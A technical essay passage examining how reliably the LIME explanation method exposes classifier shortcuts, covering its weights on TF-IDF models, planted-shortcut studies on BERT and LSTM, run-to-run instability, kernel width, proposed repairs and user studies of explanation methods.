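The simplest case is a model that outputs 1 if a text contains a certain word and 0 if it doesn't. LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and every other word a weight of 0, which matches the model exactly.

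The next case is a linear model that works on TF-IDF values (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A word has a high TF-IDF value if it is frequent in one text and rare in the collection. To calculate it, the software multiplies the number of times the word appears in the text by

`v = ln((N + 1) / (Nⱼ + 1)) + 1`

where N is the number of texts in the collection and Nⱼ is the number that contain word j. It then rescales the values so that their squares add up to 1. "Posting" appeared in about 233 of the 1,079 training posts, so its v is 2.5. A word that appears in every post has a v of 1, and a word that appears in only one has a v of 7.3.

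For this model, LIME's weight for word j is approximately

`βⱼ ≈ 1.36 × λⱼ × φⱼ`

where λⱼ is the model's own coefficient for the word and φⱼ is the word's TF-IDF value in the text. The factor exceeds 1 because deleting some words raises the rescaled values of the rest. It is the same for every word, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The derivation assumes a very wide kernel, but the formula also matched 100 runs of LIME at its default settings closely.

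Mardaoui and Garreau also show that LIME's weights for the sum of two models are the sums of its weights for each model. A random forest averages the outputs of its trees, so LIME's weight for "Posting" in the forest is the average of the weights it would give for the individual trees.

A person could read these simple models without LIME. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested LIME on neural networks with planted shortcuts. They added invented words to film reviews and Wikipedia comments and let those words determine the label. They then trained two kinds of network on a mixture of altered and ordinary texts. One was BERT, a language model already trained by Google on a large body of text, and the other was an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word.

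The networks labelled almost 100% of new texts with planted shortcuts correctly, while networks that had never seen the invented words got 50%. The invented words therefore had to be what the networks were using. Bastings and colleagues measured LIME's precision, which is the share of its top-ranked words that belonged to the shortcut. They counted the top word for one-word shortcuts and the top two for pairs. These are the ranges across three datasets, with 3,000 copies per explanation:

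| Planted shortcut | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| One word decides the label | 1.00 | 0.98–1.00 |
| One word decides the label, but only if a second word is present | 0.66–0.85 | 0.59–0.88 |
| The order of two words decides the label | 0.66–0.85 | 0.71–0.78 |

At a precision of 0.59, LIME's top two words include an average of about 1.2 of the two planted words. LIME's surrogate model has one weight per word, so it cannot represent cases where two words matter only together or only in a certain order.

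Header words are an easy case for LIME because a word like "Posting" was strong evidence of atheism by itself, wherever it appeared in the post. The newsgroup classifiers worked on bags of words, so they could not have learned rules about word order, as networks that read whole sentences can. Bastings and colleagues cite earlier work in which BERT classifiers largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10", although the "3" alone is not evidence of a bad review.

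LIME's precision also depended on its settings. With only 100 copies, its precision on one-word shortcuts in BERT fell from 1.00 to 0.67 for the Wikipedia comments. Going from 1,000 copies to 3,000 made little difference. The results above come from replacing words with a marker for an unknown word. Deleting the words instead, as LIME normally does, gave lower precision on average.

A simpler method did better than LIME on BERT. It scores each word by how sensitive the output is to small changes in the numbers that represent the word, and its precision was 0.87 to 1.00 on all the shortcuts. But on two-word shortcuts in the LSTM, its precision was only 0.50 to 0.56, and LIME did better. A developer who doesn't know what kind of shortcut to expect would have trouble choosing between the two methods.

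Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, argue that LIME can give weight to irrelevant features even with no sampling error. They describe a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input where feature 6 is negative, features 3 and 4 do not affect the output. But a method that also varies feature 6 will produce inputs where they do, so it may attribute some of the output to them.

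Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants to know. Someone who wants the reasons for one decision gets two irrelevant features, but a developer looking for shortcuts might want to know that the model starts using features 3 and 4 as soon as feature 6 changes.

### Reruns and kernel width

Two runs of LIME on the same post delete different words, so they produce slightly different weights. This noise matters most for words with small weights. In the tutorial's explanation of post 83, the weight of "Posting" was more than ten times that of "have" or "There". A rerun could easily replace those two with other words, but is very unlikely to drop "Posting".

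Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, ran LIME 100 times on the same 20 Newsgroups post. The classifier was a Naive Bayes model that distinguished atheist from Christian posts with 90.7% accuracy. The six words LIME chose varied between runs, and many of the frequent choices had nothing to do with religion. Only the variation counts against LIME, since the classifier may really have used the irrelevant words.

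A second task was to separate posts about electronics from posts about cryptography. For one post in this task, LIME selected the same three words in all 100 runs: "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom".

More copies reduce the noise, but it is hard to know in advance how many are enough. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the weights converge as copies are added, but their guarantee requires a number of copies that grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words and with e^(10/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the second factor alone is about 10^69. In their experiments, however, 5,000 copies were enough for short restaurant reviews.

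LIME's explanations can depend on the kernel width, which sets how much LIME counts copies that have lost many words. Generating more copies does not help in choosing the width. When Mardaoui and Garreau plotted the weight of the word "came" in one text at different widths, it was negative at about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the width and call the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

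The sign can change because the two widths measure different things. A copy that has lost half of its distinct words has half the original's weight at the default width, but only about 0.01 of it at a width of 0.1. The narrow kernel therefore measures the effect of "came" in a nearly complete text, while the default also gives a lot of weight to its effect in fragments. Both effects are real properties of the classifier, but a user who sees only one explanation will not know about the other.

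A narrow kernel seems natural for a method meant to be local, and Zhang and colleagues found some support for it using invented numerical data, where they knew which features mattered in each region. At the default setting, LIME often picked features that mattered across the whole dataset instead of those that mattered near the input. When they sampled ten times closer to one input, LIME found the right features. But a narrow kernel also leaves fewer copies with any real influence, which increases the noise.

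How unstable LIME appears also depends on how researchers compare its explanations. Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, compared LIME's explanations of a short medical text before and after a small change in wording. The two explanations were 75% similar by one measure and 10% by another.

The stricter measure counts only words that have the same rank in both lists. By that measure, the tutorial's and Salesforce's explanations of post 83 would show little agreement, because the same four words come first in both lists but only "edu" has the same rank. Someone checking whether the classifier relies on a shortcut would learn the same thing from either list, so some reports of instability probably exaggerate the problem for this purpose.

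A developer can deliberately build a model that misleads LIME, so a reassuring explanation of a model from an untrusted source proves little.

### Attempts to repair LIME

Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, list nearly fifty modified versions of LIME and sort the faults these versions address into five groups. The altered copies may not represent the region around the input, the surrogate may approximate the model poorly, and the explanations may be unstable, hard to read or slow to produce.

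The review gives little help in choosing among the repairs, because about half have no public code and many papers compare a new version only with the original LIME. Only two of the repairs are specifically for text. One of these replaces words with similar ones instead of deleting them, so the altered copies still make sense.

Two recent papers propose fixes to LIME and report large gains. *ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the boundary where the model's label changes. It takes points near the input and looks for the smallest change to each that flips the label, then for the smallest change that flips it back. It trains the surrogate on the resulting pairs of points, which lie just on either side of the boundary.

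Khadka and colleagues tested ABLE on 18 combinations of six tabular datasets and three kinds of neural network. ABLE was more faithful than LIME and three later variants in 16 of them. It ranked best for stability in 12, with ties in 4. They tried four versions of ABLE in every combination, which gave it more chances to come first.

*Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) modifies LIME by drawing samples directly from the neighbourhood of the input and fitting a nonlinear surrogate instead of a linear one. Its error in imitating the classifier was 64.8% lower than LIME's, averaged over five tabular datasets, three kinds of classifier and several kernel widths.

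Most of that gain seems to come from the sampling. LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate, had 47% lower error than LIME. The comparison favours both methods, because Shrestha and colleagues measured error on points drawn the same way as the training samples. They did not measure stability.

Neither fix has an obvious equivalent for newsgroup posts. Both rely on small changes to numbers, such as a person's age or income, whereas a word is either in a post or not.

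### Flaws that nobody suspects

People can miss a shortcut even when LIME shows it to them every time. Zhang and colleagues treated "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" as relevant to the subject of the post, and wrote that these words make the classifier seem very credible. But David Sternlight was a frequent poster to the cryptography group, and Netcom was an internet provider whose name appeared in email addresses, so "sternlight" and "netcom" are the same kind of artefact as "Keith" and "caltech". Zhang and colleagues had read the LIME paper and were looking for uninformative words, but these two looked like technical terms.

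Experimental evidence also suggests that showing the right features is not enough. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures that showed every bird against sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. After they removed the animals, the network still sorted the backgrounds with 97% accuracy. LIME was one of 15 explanation methods they tested, and its explanations did highlight the background.

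They then asked 54 people to rate dog-breed classifiers that a company wanted to sell. Participants saw explanations from three gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel, but not from LIME. Most noticed that the explanations of a classifier that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some still recommended that classifier. Across all the kinds of flaw in the study, people relied mainly on the classifier's predictions.

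The participants in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues were 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned one group that the classifier might rely on irrelevant signals and told the other group nothing. Each person rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The median ratings were:

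| What people saw | Sound classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, no warning | Flawed classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad (highlights influential pixels) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (tests for a concept that the user names) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |

People conclusively rejected the flawed classifier only when they had been warned and saw TCAV, not with any of the other methods. TCAV can only test for a named concept, so it suits people who already suspect a problem.

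People who saw only predictions gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4, and each kind of explanation lowered this to 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the sound classifier's median stayed at 4, so these explanations didn't just make people distrust everything. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a company could easily go ahead with a classifier that its testers were unsure about.

Adebayo and colleagues also found that explanations can highlight a feature the network ignores. They planted a hospital tag in X-rays and trained some networks to rely on it and others to ignore it. The gradient-based methods often highlighted the tag for both groups, so a user who saw it highlighted could reject a sound network. Both studies used only images, and the 2022 study did not test LIME, so they are indirect evidence about LIME's word lists. A word like "Host" is probably easier to recognise as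 irrelevant than a patch of pixels.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) offer a partial reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*. They trained 100 networks with a planted flaw and 100 without, then trained a classifier to tell from an explanation which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with highlighted images from one dataset and at least 98% of the time with those from another.

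In the second dataset, the classifier was just as accurate for pictures without the planted signal, where a person would see nothing odd, so the explanations contained information about the flaw that people could not use. But the classifier had learned from dozens of networks with the same planted signal. A developer looking for an unknown flaw has no such examples, so the result does not show how to find one. Cardozo and colleagues also tested only images, using another gradient-based method, Integrated Gradients.

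Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, tested LIME with people, though on tables of data about adults and their incomes. In some of the datasets, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with the average age, 38, to imitate a common way of filling in missing values. Participants decided whether a model had learned from data with this error. They practised on 15 examples with feedback, then answered 15 more without it.

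| What people saw (20 people each) | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 67.4% |
| GAM (a model with a readable curve for each feature) | 64.4% |
| LIME | 48.0% |
| Predictions only | 40.7% |

SHAP scores a feature by its average effect on the output across combinations of the other features. Its users did significantly better than people who saw only predictions, but LIME's users did not. LIME's users did no better than guessing, which would have been right half the time.

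Chen and colleagues also trained a program to answer the same question from the same information. Given explanations of 1,000 predictions at a time, it was right 100% of the time with SHAP and 75.9% of the time with LIME. LIME's weights evidently contained less information about this error, so the fault was not just in how people read the explanations.

LIME helped people more than SHAP did in another task, in which Chen and colleagues asked whether a model's output would rise if a certain feature increased. LIME's users were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% for SHAP's users and 48.6% for people without explanations. LIME's weights estimate how the output changes with each feature, so they nearly answer that question directly.
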